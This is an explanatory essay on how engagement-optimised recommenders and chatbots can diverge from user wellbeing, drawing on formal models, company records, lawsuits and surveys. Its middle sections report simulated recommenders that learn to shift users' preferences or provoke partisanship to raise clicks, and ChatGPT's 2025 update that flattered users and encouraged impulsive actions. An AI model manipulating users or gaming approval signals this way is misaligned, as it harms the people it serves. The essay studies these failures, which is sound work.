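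Features of the app can also help test whether content is moreish. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item that isn't moreish, has no value and doesn't satisfy anyone's wish for content. If one item in ten is such a break, p, q and v become weighted averages of the feed and the break. For a feed with p = 0.8, q = 0.8 and v = 2, this shortens the average session from 9 items to about 8.1 and raises welfare from 1 to about 1.9. If p is 0 instead, the breaks lower welfare from 5 to about 4.4. If many people leave right after a break, that would suggest the feed is moreish. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

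These inferences rest on a guess about how each feature works, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data alone can't supply it. Their analysis of menus shows how such guesses can fail. A larger menu of videos lets the reflective self find something better, but it also gives the impulsive self more chances to find something irresistible. If each video has a 20% chance of being irresistible, the chance that at least one is rises from 67% in a menu of five to 89% in a menu of ten. A site that chooses its menu size by engagement will therefore tend to show too many options. But the opposite can also happen, because a user who fears being drawn in becomes pickier about staying.

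### How much depends on the assumptions

The model treats items as independent draws from a fixed pool, so watching one gripping clip doesn't make the next one more gripping, but real feeds respond to what people watch. Suppose the chance of taking another item is 0.5 once the reflective self has had enough, then climbs to 0.6, 0.7 and finally 0.8 as the feed adapts, and stays there. The expected number of unwanted items is then about 1.9, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 0.5. Boredom could instead lower the number. The assumption that the reflective self abruptly has "enough" matters less, because Kleinberg and colleagues also work out a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it, and the user behaves in much the same way.

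Welfare never falls below zero in the model because users who expect to lose from a visit stay away. They don't need to know p, q and v for this, but they do need an accurate idea of how much a typical visit is worth. Suppose the user in the earlier example believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. The user expects a visit to be worth 4, but the average visit lasts 14 items and is worth 5 − 9 = −4. The user keeps coming back as long as the mistake lasts, so the platform sees no drop in visits that would reveal the problem. People are poor at predicting their own enjoyment, which suggests that the model may be too optimistic. Experiments that measure self-control problems on social media bear directly on this question.

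The results depend most on the assumption that the reflective self is the real one, a value judgement that Kleinberg and colleagues state openly on a poster about the model. If each item in the second phase also gives the impulsive self pleasure that ought to count, worth h, then each of these items changes welfare by h − W instead of −W. At p = 0.8, total welfare becomes 5 + 4(h − 1), which is 1 if h = 0, 3 if h = 0.5, and 7 if h = 1.5. Whenever the pleasure is worth more than the alternative use of the time, the feed that is hardest to stop using is also the best one for the user. That could well be true for a tired person with nothing else to do.

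The model therefore proves only that a benevolent platform with unlimited session data can make its users worse off, provided that people sometimes keep watching when it isn't worth it to them. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate p, q or v for any real platform, and they list this among the questions for future work. Later designs such as "System-2 recommenders" and the model in "Recommendation and Temptation" are meant to infer the reflective self's values from other behaviour.

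### Clicks that ignore how much the user gains

Engagement can also mislead when users always make the best choice available. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no impulsive self. At each visit, the system shows two items, and the user picks the better one, or neither if doing something else is better. A click records that the user picked something, but not how much it was worth to them.

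Items are either popular or niche. Popular items have the same average value for everyone, which is 1 in the main example. A small fraction f of users are fans of niche items and value them at (1 − f)/f, while everyone else values them at −1. If 5% of users are fans, each fan values niche items at 19. The average value of niche items across all users is always zero, as is the average value of doing something else. Every option's value also includes a random element, so people don't always make the same choice.

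If the system shows a first-time visitor two popular items, the visitor picks one about 84% of the time. If it shows one popular and one niche item, a fan of the niche item almost certainly picks something, but anyone else does so only about 76% of the time. Discovering a fan therefore adds at most 16 percentage points of engagement per visit, however much the fan loves the niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows niche items to anyone. This holds however much weight the platform gives to the future, as long as it discounts the future at all.

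Their remedy is to start every user with one popular item and one niche item. The system keeps showing this mix until the user's choices push the probability that the user is a fan below its starting value, then switches to two popular items. Most people who aren't fans reveal this on the first visit, so the experiment is short. The next table compares this policy with showing only popular items. The discount factor δ is the weight on each visit relative to the one before it.

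| δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that optimizes for the long run gives up almost nothing and its users gain enormously, even though it never measures utility. But the size of the gain depends on an extreme case, because the percentages are for the limit in which the share of fans approaches zero while the value of niche items to each fan grows without bound. Nearly everyone is slightly worse off for a visit or so, and the whole average gain goes to a vanishingly small group, so a platform that aimed to help the typical user rather than raise the average would see no improvement.

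The conflict also depends on fans being rare. With δ = 0.99 in the same choice formulas, the mixed policy also produces more engagement once more than about one user in 160 is a fan. A patient platform that maximizes engagement would then try the niche items on its own. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the system knew nothing in advance about values and users' values for niche items varied more smoothly. The system showed mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then showed whichever type the user had chosen more often. Engagement and utility again diverged when few users had a positive value for niche items.

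The remedy reduces engagement only slightly because a user who dislikes the niche item can choose the popular one beside it. On an app that plays one video at a time, a niche video replaces the popular one. Under the same choice formula, someone who isn't a fan would accept the niche video about 27% of the time, compared with 73% for a popular video. The loss in engagement is then several times larger than with two items side by side. The result therefore applies better to a page of recommendations than to a feed of full-screen clips. The model also leaves out boredom and changing tastes, and it includes only one niche.

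### Users who steer by refusing

Many people know that the system learns from what they do, and some skip a video they would enjoy to avoid seeing more like it. The models so far have left out such attempts to influence the feed. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must think for this to be worthwhile. He models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the users commit first, and the algorithm chooses the response that maximizes engagement.

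One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a certain singer, whose songs are engaging and distracting. Her reflective self decides whether to accept a suggestion, and her impulsive self then determines how long she listens. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes when she accepts the singer and for 10 when she accepts calm music. If she accepts the singer every time, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will suggest nothing else. Even if she accepts the singer only half the time, each suggestion yields an average of 15 minutes, which is still more than the 10 from calm music. Calm music yields more listening time only if she refuses the singer more than two-thirds of the time.

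Each refusal costs her something, because she would have enjoyed the song. Call the reward from calm music r(b) and the reward from the singer r(a), and let γ be her discount factor. In the simplest case, she refuses once, gets nothing now, and gets r(b) at every later step. If she gives in, she gets r(a) at every step, starting now. Refusing is better when γ·r(b) is greater than r(a). Shirali turns this into a time horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must satisfy

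1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, she must look more than 2 steps ahead. This rises to more than 5 steps if the singer is worth 8, and more than 20 if the singer is worth 9.5. When her horizon is too short, her best strategy is to accept everything, and the algorithm then gives her what suits its objective. She needs a longer horizon when the two options are closer in value. Less is then at stake at each step, but the losses can add up over months of use.

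Other users affect her too, because the algorithm bases its first guess about a new session on everyone's behaviour. If a large enough share of users want calm music, their refusals shift that guess in her favour, and she may never have to steer the algorithm herself. The threshold applies to people whose wishes are unusual among the platform's users, so the work of steering falls on them.

Shirali finds that a small nuisance can make steering easier. Suppose the app has a button for showing disinterest. Pressing it gives her no benefit and takes a little effort, valued at 0.5. She can press it whenever the singer comes up and still listen to just under a third of those suggestions. Pressing the button identifies her without her having to refuse everything. With rewards of 10 and 8, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to about 3.9. A "not interested" button has this structure, provided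 the platform acts on it.

He extends the argument to chatbots. A company that charges for each call to its chatbot earns more from long conversations, which may suit a student but not an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by affirming whatever they say, even if that delays their progress.

These results rest on the generous assumptions that users know how rewarding each item will be and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Someone who doesn't know why the feed keeps suggesting the singer can't work out that she should refuse two-thirds of the time. Shirali cites earlier evidence that people adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations, but his paper contains no data on how many users look far enough ahead. He also treats a person's aim as fixed only for one session, so the same listener may want the singer that evening.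 A system that applied her refusals at work to her evening recommendations would then again misjudge what she wants.

### Systems that change what users want

In all of these models, the user's tastes are fixed. But a system rewarded for long-run engagement can also gain by changing those tastes to make users easier to engage. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this possibility with synthetic users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

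Carroll and colleagues represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with similar tastes close together. All the users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement from users who moved there. After each recommendation, users drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory about how people choose their own tastes. The researchers then trained a short-sighted recommender, which maximized engagement at each step, and a long-term one that used reinforcement learning.

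Carroll and colleagues scored what users consumed against three sets of preferences: the ones users had at that moment, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the feed had been random. They call preference changes under a random feed "natural" shifts, using them as a rough stand-in for the changes that would occur with no recommender.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
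|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle. What they then consumed had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. An engagement metric can't detect this because it measures the value of each item under the user's preferences at the time. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier abstract of the work, therefore rejects the idea that keeping recommenders short-sighted is enough to prevent the problem.

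Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term system on all three scores at once (last row of the table). This kept users much closer to their starting and "natural" preferences, which is unsurprising because the system was trained to raise those scores. But engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-term system, and slightly lower than with the short-sighted one.

The penalty also applies to every unusual change, whether or not it is harmful. It can penalize a feed for leading someone to love chamber music just as it can for drawing someone into celebrity feuds. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems. They offer it as a cautious way to flag changes for closer inspection and do not claim to define which changes are bad.

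A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tested whether a neural network could estimate them from records of what users saw and chose. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the harmful one's score. The unpenalized long-term system's estimated score, measured against users' starting preferences, was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. A company that used such estimates might choose correctly between two systems but could wrongly conclude that a single system was safe.

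Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this kind of behaviour precisely. In their causal diagram, a recommendation influences the user's hidden opinions, which influence later clicks, which produce reward. User tampering is "learnable" if a system could raise its expected reward through this path. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. An incentive to tamper may therefore exist even if no system has learned to act on it.

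Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left user clicks on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on other posts 10% of the time. Based on studies of polarization on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

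They trained the system with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify the type of user. Then, mainly in the second quarter, it showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. Those posts made them more partisan, so they clicked more on left-wing posts later. The system tampered with every user except the centrist.

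A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing posts raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%. Showing them loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, so a system that counted only the next click would not show them. But if 15 posts remain afterward, the higher rate adds 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 expected clicks. With only six posts left, the gain would be 2.1, and provoking the user would reduce total clicks.

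Kasirzadeh and Evans also describe a problem with rewarding the system for the clicks a user would have made with their original opinions. This reward removes the incentive to change those opinions, but a user who becomes interested in politics through a friend would keep getting a feed built for someone without that interest. To avoid this, designers would need to know how the user's opinions would have developed without the system.

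Both simulations show that a learning system will change its users if doing so raises its reward and the system can learn how. The researchers built both conditions into their simulations. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their setup so that the long-term system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may lack this property. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarization greatly simplified. They also avoided the deep-learning version of their method, which is more practical for large platforms, because only the simple version is guaranteed to approach the best policy. A system with millions of users and items might never find a way to raise its reward by changing its users, even if one existed.

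Neither team used data from real users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other major platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, but it remains unclear how many use it for long-term goals, where the incentive to manipulate users is strongest.

Testing a deployed system for tampering would be difficult even with full access to it. The definition compares the system with one trained where recommendations don't change opinions, which is possible only in a simulation. Investigators could look for the pattern that Q-learning produced, in which a system repeatedly shows people posts they are unlikely to click on and then collects more clicks on something else. But a system that was only trying out niche items, as Besbes and colleagues recommend,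 would also begin by showing many people things they don't want. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to measure whether users' opinions had changed, which they can't do from click records alone.

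## What company records and court cases show

The models in the previous section used no data from real platforms. Companies hold such data but rarely publish it, so outsiders rely on company announcements, leaked documents and evidence from lawsuits. These records are good evidence of what a company rewarded and what its employees knew, but much weaker evidence of how a product affects its average user, because a publicist, a whistleblower or a lawyer selected them for a purpose.

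### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube picked its suggested videos to increase views. A view began with a click, so the system favoured videos with enticing titles and preview images, even if people left after a few seconds. In a blog post that year, YouTube joked about creators who put cleavage in their preview images to attract clicks, and said it now favoured videos people actually watched.

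Under the new target, YouTube wanted suggestions that would lengthen the whole session, including whatever the viewer watched after the suggested video. Creators were already trying to exploit the system, some by making their videos shorter so that more people would finish them, and others by making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire. In October 2012 it extended the new target to search and described the results of its tests there as "less clicking, more watching".

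YouTube took increases in viewing time and average view length as a sign that people were happier with what they found, but these were the numbers it had set out to raise. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that longer sessions can come from better videos or from videos that are harder to stop watching. Switching to watch time was probably still an improvement on counting clicks. Someone who opens a video and leaves at once has usually learned that it wasn't what the title promised, and the video gains almost no watch time from that view.

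Accounts conflict on the immediate effect. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views had fallen since January, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. It concluded that total time on the site had fallen too, but YouTube said that total viewing time had risen immediately. The average rose by about 17%, so total viewing would have fallen only if views had dropped by more than about 14%. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* later reported YouTube's claim that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change. Some of that growth would surely have happened anyway, as more people bought smartphones and uploaded videos.

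Watch time was a flawed measure too, because people will also watch trashy or worse material. By 2019 YouTube was under pressure over harmful videos, and its executives had begun to talk about rewarding "responsibility". Fortune (2019) reported that the company wouldn't discuss its new metrics or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

YouTube gave more detail in a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who worked on recommendations. The company asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gave the video four or five. Because most viewers never answer a survey, it trained a model to predict the answers, as Meta later did for Reels, its short videos. These surveys have supplemented watch time without replacing it. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide by a company that sells video statistics,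 lists surveys, likes and shares as signals YouTube uses alongside watch time.

### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, announced that the company would ask its product teams to encourage "meaningful social interactions" instead of finding relevant content. He said that posts from businesses and the media were crowding out posts from friends. He justified the change by its effect on wellbeing, citing research suggesting that contact with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading or watching may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

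To put this goal into a ranking formula, Facebook had to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Reporting on them, the Wall Street Journal described a points system in which a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. The system adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected, but not for whether a comment was friendly or insulting.

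Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensational posts because such posts now reached more people. Some European parties told the company that they had made their messages more negative in response to the change. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. These findings illustrate Goodhart's law, since comments became a less reliable sign of friendly contact once Facebook began rewarding people for provoking them.

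The documents also show that Facebook's staff worried during 2017 about people commenting and posting less, a decline the new formula seemed likely to reverse. Zuckerberg may have wanted to improve users' wellbeing, but the measure he chose also served the company's interest in keeping users active.

Facebook corrected the formula in pieces. In 2020 it removed a term that boosted health and civic posts likely to set off long chains of resharing and comments. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this fix to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions. By then, Facebook used the points total to decide which product changes to launch as well as to rank posts, so engineers who wanted to repair the formula had to show that their repair wouldn't lower the total.

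Facebook's change to the angry reaction shows that such repairs can be made without reducing user activity. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The Washington Post, also drawing on the disclosed documents, reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and that their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

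Facebook responded to the disclosures by saying that political divisions had been growing long before 2018 and that a ranking change hadn't caused them. The documents don't refute this. They are strong evidence that publishers changed what they posted, but they don't establish how the ranking change affected the average reader's mood or life satisfaction.

Another set of Haugen's documents included a finding, stressed in early coverage, that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook answered that the same research covered twelve problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that for eleven of them, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both statements could be accurate, and both relied on teenagers' own opinions about what had affected them.

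### OpenAI rewards approval

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, writes answers instead of ranking posts, but OpenAI also trains it to raise a reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the process. During training, the model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them using a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, then adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. As with a feed, the outcome depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each.

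On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

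OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably pushed the model further toward flattery. The company called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings likely contributed, but OpenAI didn't report a test that removed only that signal, so its account doesn't show how much.

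OpenAI could also have stopped the update before release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests, none of the tests required for launch measured flattery, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it had the same bias as the training. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model in a trial.

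A thumbs-up is an explicit rating, so this failure differs from those at YouTube and Facebook. Replacing behaviour with ratings doesn't solve the problem if people give them too early. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be delighted by an encouraging answer and regret following it six months later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

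In that first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and standing instructions to discourage flattery. It later said it would also test for flattery before each launch and block a release over a problem with the model's behaviour, even when A/B test results looked good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considered useful.

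In an August 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests that the product is useful. Like other retention metrics, this one doesn't show why people return, which could be for good advice or for praise. OpenAI hasn't published how it weights these goals, so outsiders can't check how closely its training follows them.

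### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Google's YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury decided that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages, recommended another $3 million as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

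Her lawyers built the case around design because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. They concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that the feed never ends. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, these features could make a feed more moreish without improving anything in it. The jury wasn't comparing two ranking formulas, so its verdict doesn't show how much of the harm came from ranking by predicted engagement and how much from features that would also operate in a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

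At the trial's opening, the Associated Press reported, the plaintiff's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino, and a conversation in which a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and its staff to pushers. He also presented Project Myst, a Meta study of teenagers and their parents, which he said showed that children who had been through stressful events were especially vulnerable and that parental supervision made little difference. When Zuckerberg testified, Lanier asked him about emails from 2014 and 2015 that set goals of increasing time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg answered that Meta had once given its teams such goals but had since changed its approach.

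The emails are the best of this evidence about what Meta optimised, because they concern an explicit target and Zuckerberg didn't deny that such targets had existed. An employee's remark about drugs shows that someone inside the company was uneasy or making a dark joke, but it doesn't measure how many users had lost control.

Meta's lawyers attributed Kaley's difficulties to her troubled home life, and the company maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. KIRO 7's *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them* reports that YouTube's core argument to the jury was that it offers video sharing and streaming and is not a social media platform. The label matters less than the design, because autoplay works in much the same way on a video site.

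Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, leaving their detailed arguments for later. The appeals will probably depend partly on whether the lawyers' case about design was really about content, since the companies raised that objection throughout the trial.

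Even if the verdict stands, it is a finding about one person. Under California law, a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause of a harm, so the jury could accept that Kaley had other troubles and still hold the companies liable. Jurors had to compare her life with the life she might have had without the apps, and they had no comparison group. The verdict could be correct whether the apps seriously harm one young user in ten or one in ten thousand.

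### Settlements and undisclosed evidence

A much larger trial opened in a California federal court in August 2026. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that 29 state attorneys general accused Meta of intentionally designing addictive systems despite knowing the risks. Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens* reported that the states told the jury in opening statements that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry.

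On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the figure at $17.1 billion. Other reports include more states and territories and give totals of $18 billion or more. CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports that $5 billion of the money depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

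The size of a settlement is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Before the trial, some projections put Meta's possible losses above $1 trillion. A company facing that risk might pay $17 billion even if it thought it would probably win, because a 2% chance of a $1 trillion judgment is an expected loss of $20 billion.

Settlements also stop evidence from becoming public. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling before trial spares executives from testifying and keeps insider documents out of public view. In the states' case, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified a day before the deal, but Zuckerberg hadn't yet taken the stand. A second group of plaintiffs in Los Angeles settled with TikTok, YouTube and Meta by the end of October, and with Snap on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The first school district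 chosen for trial also settled with all the companies. The public record therefore contains what came out before each case ended, and neither side chose that material to be representative of users.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that by October a court had ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer. This case also concerned the sexual exploitation of young people, so the sum doesn't measure harm from engagement ranking. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October came from a separate lawsuit over misleading statements, mainly about privacy.

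### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Critics, including Mike Masnick in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argue that the March verdicts went further than the scientific evidence supports. Masnick contends that social media isn't inherently harmful to children but causes serious problems for a small group, and that broad bans and lawsuits would hurt the many young people who benefit from it. He also objects to the legal theory, arguing that how a platform presents other people's posts is an editorial decision and that calling it a product defect evades Section 230.

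Masnick relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, to explain why researchers disagree about the word "addiction." Some think compulsive use shares enough features with addiction to justify the diagnosis, including loss of control, symptoms resembling withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Others reply that the evidence for true dependency relies on self-reports, that researchers haven't replicated important findings, and that many heavy users aren't seriously impaired unless they had earlier problems. Nesi thinks the word may be right for a small number of people who can't stop despite significant damage to their lives, but is wrong for the vast majority.

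Clinicians who defend the term "social media addiction" concede that neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it. In a Business Standard article on the verdict, psychiatrists in India argue that the label matters less than the pattern, which includes compulsion and reaching for the phone without thinking. They compare unpredictable likes and comments to the rewards of gambling. The World Health Organization already recognises gaming disorder, so a diagnosis doesn't have to involve a drug. But psychiatrists mostly see people who are in trouble, so we can't infer from their experience how common the pattern is among everyone else. The article also mentions links between heavy use and anxiety, but anxious people may use their phones more. Experiments in which people leave social media are a better way to test which causes the other.

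The critics can also be answered on legal grounds, because the jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, not whether social media addicts people in general. She could belong to the small group that Nesi has in mind. *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that a California court admitted expert testimony on social media addiction in the litigation over these platforms. That ruling let jurors hear the experts but didn't endorse their conclusions.

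The critics are therefore right that nobody should use the verdict as evidence that most teenagers are addicted, but this doesn't show the jury got Kaley's case wrong. Nesi herself thinks keeping the word "addiction" for the worst cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable, because calling everyone an addict shifts attention from a product's design to diagnosing individuals.

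The argument that engagement can diverge from wellbeing doesn't depend on the term "addiction." Someone who regularly watches for twenty minutes longer than is worthwhile to them is worse off, even if they meet no definition of addiction.

### The European Commission and TikTok

European regulators have challenged the same features without having to prove that they injured a particular person. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do either. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system.

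The Commission says that constantly rewarding users with new videos shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" and can reduce self-control. It accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. An engagement team could count high values on both measures as success.

TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls, but the Commission found the time limits too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for many parents. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings are "categorically false and entirely meritless". He notes that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance,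 TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025.

In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram. After Meta's American settlement, members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission was moving too slowly. A Commission spokesperson replied on 3 September that a deal with only one or two safety measures would not be enough, and that neither company had yet offered anything satisfactory (Eunews, 2026).

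On 6 November the European Commission objected to the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same. The Commission was especially concerned about videos on sadness, isolation and body image. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the app kept suggesting similar videos even after users said they disliked them. Shirali's model assumed that a "not interested" button changes what the algorithm shows next. If the Commission is right, TikTok users who try to steer their feed get little control over it.

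Both findings about TikTok are preliminary, and the company can inspect the Commission's files and defend itself before any final decision. The Commission used internal TikTok data that the public can't examine. It assessed whether TikTok had evaluated and reduced a risk, and did not estimate how the feed changes an average user's wellbeing.

The Commission's suggested remedies for TikTok include relying more on what users say they want and no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, because it favors videos people can't stop watching. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 because ranking by clicks favored misleading videos. Without viewing time, TikTok would have to rely on other signals, and Facebook's experience suggests that comments and reshares are no safer. A viewer who lingers or comments on a sad video may not want to see more like it.

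## Surveys that compare what users engage with and what they say they value

Researchers can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Several teams have compared people's answers with the posts they engaged with or the posts a ranking system chose for them.

### An audit of Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their engagement-ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts the participant followed. The two sets excluded advertisements and shared an average of 2.35 posts. The participant then answered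 questions about all the posts, shuffled together. People could take part up to four times, and the researchers analysed 1,730 completed surveys.

The newest-first feed is a useful baseline because it reflects the participant's own choice of accounts. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in either feed, so a difference between the two feeds is evidence of the ranking's effect.

The main question was whether participants wanted to see posts like this one when they used Twitter.

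| Answer | All posts, newest first | All posts, ranked | Political posts, newest first | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Milli and colleagues scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and averaged the scores for each participant. The ranked feed scored 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the baseline over all posts and 0.18 SD lower for political posts. Chance alone would seldom produce differences this large (p = 0.02 and p = 0.005). The two feeds contained similar numbers of political posts, so the ranked feed must have scored higher on nonpolitical posts.

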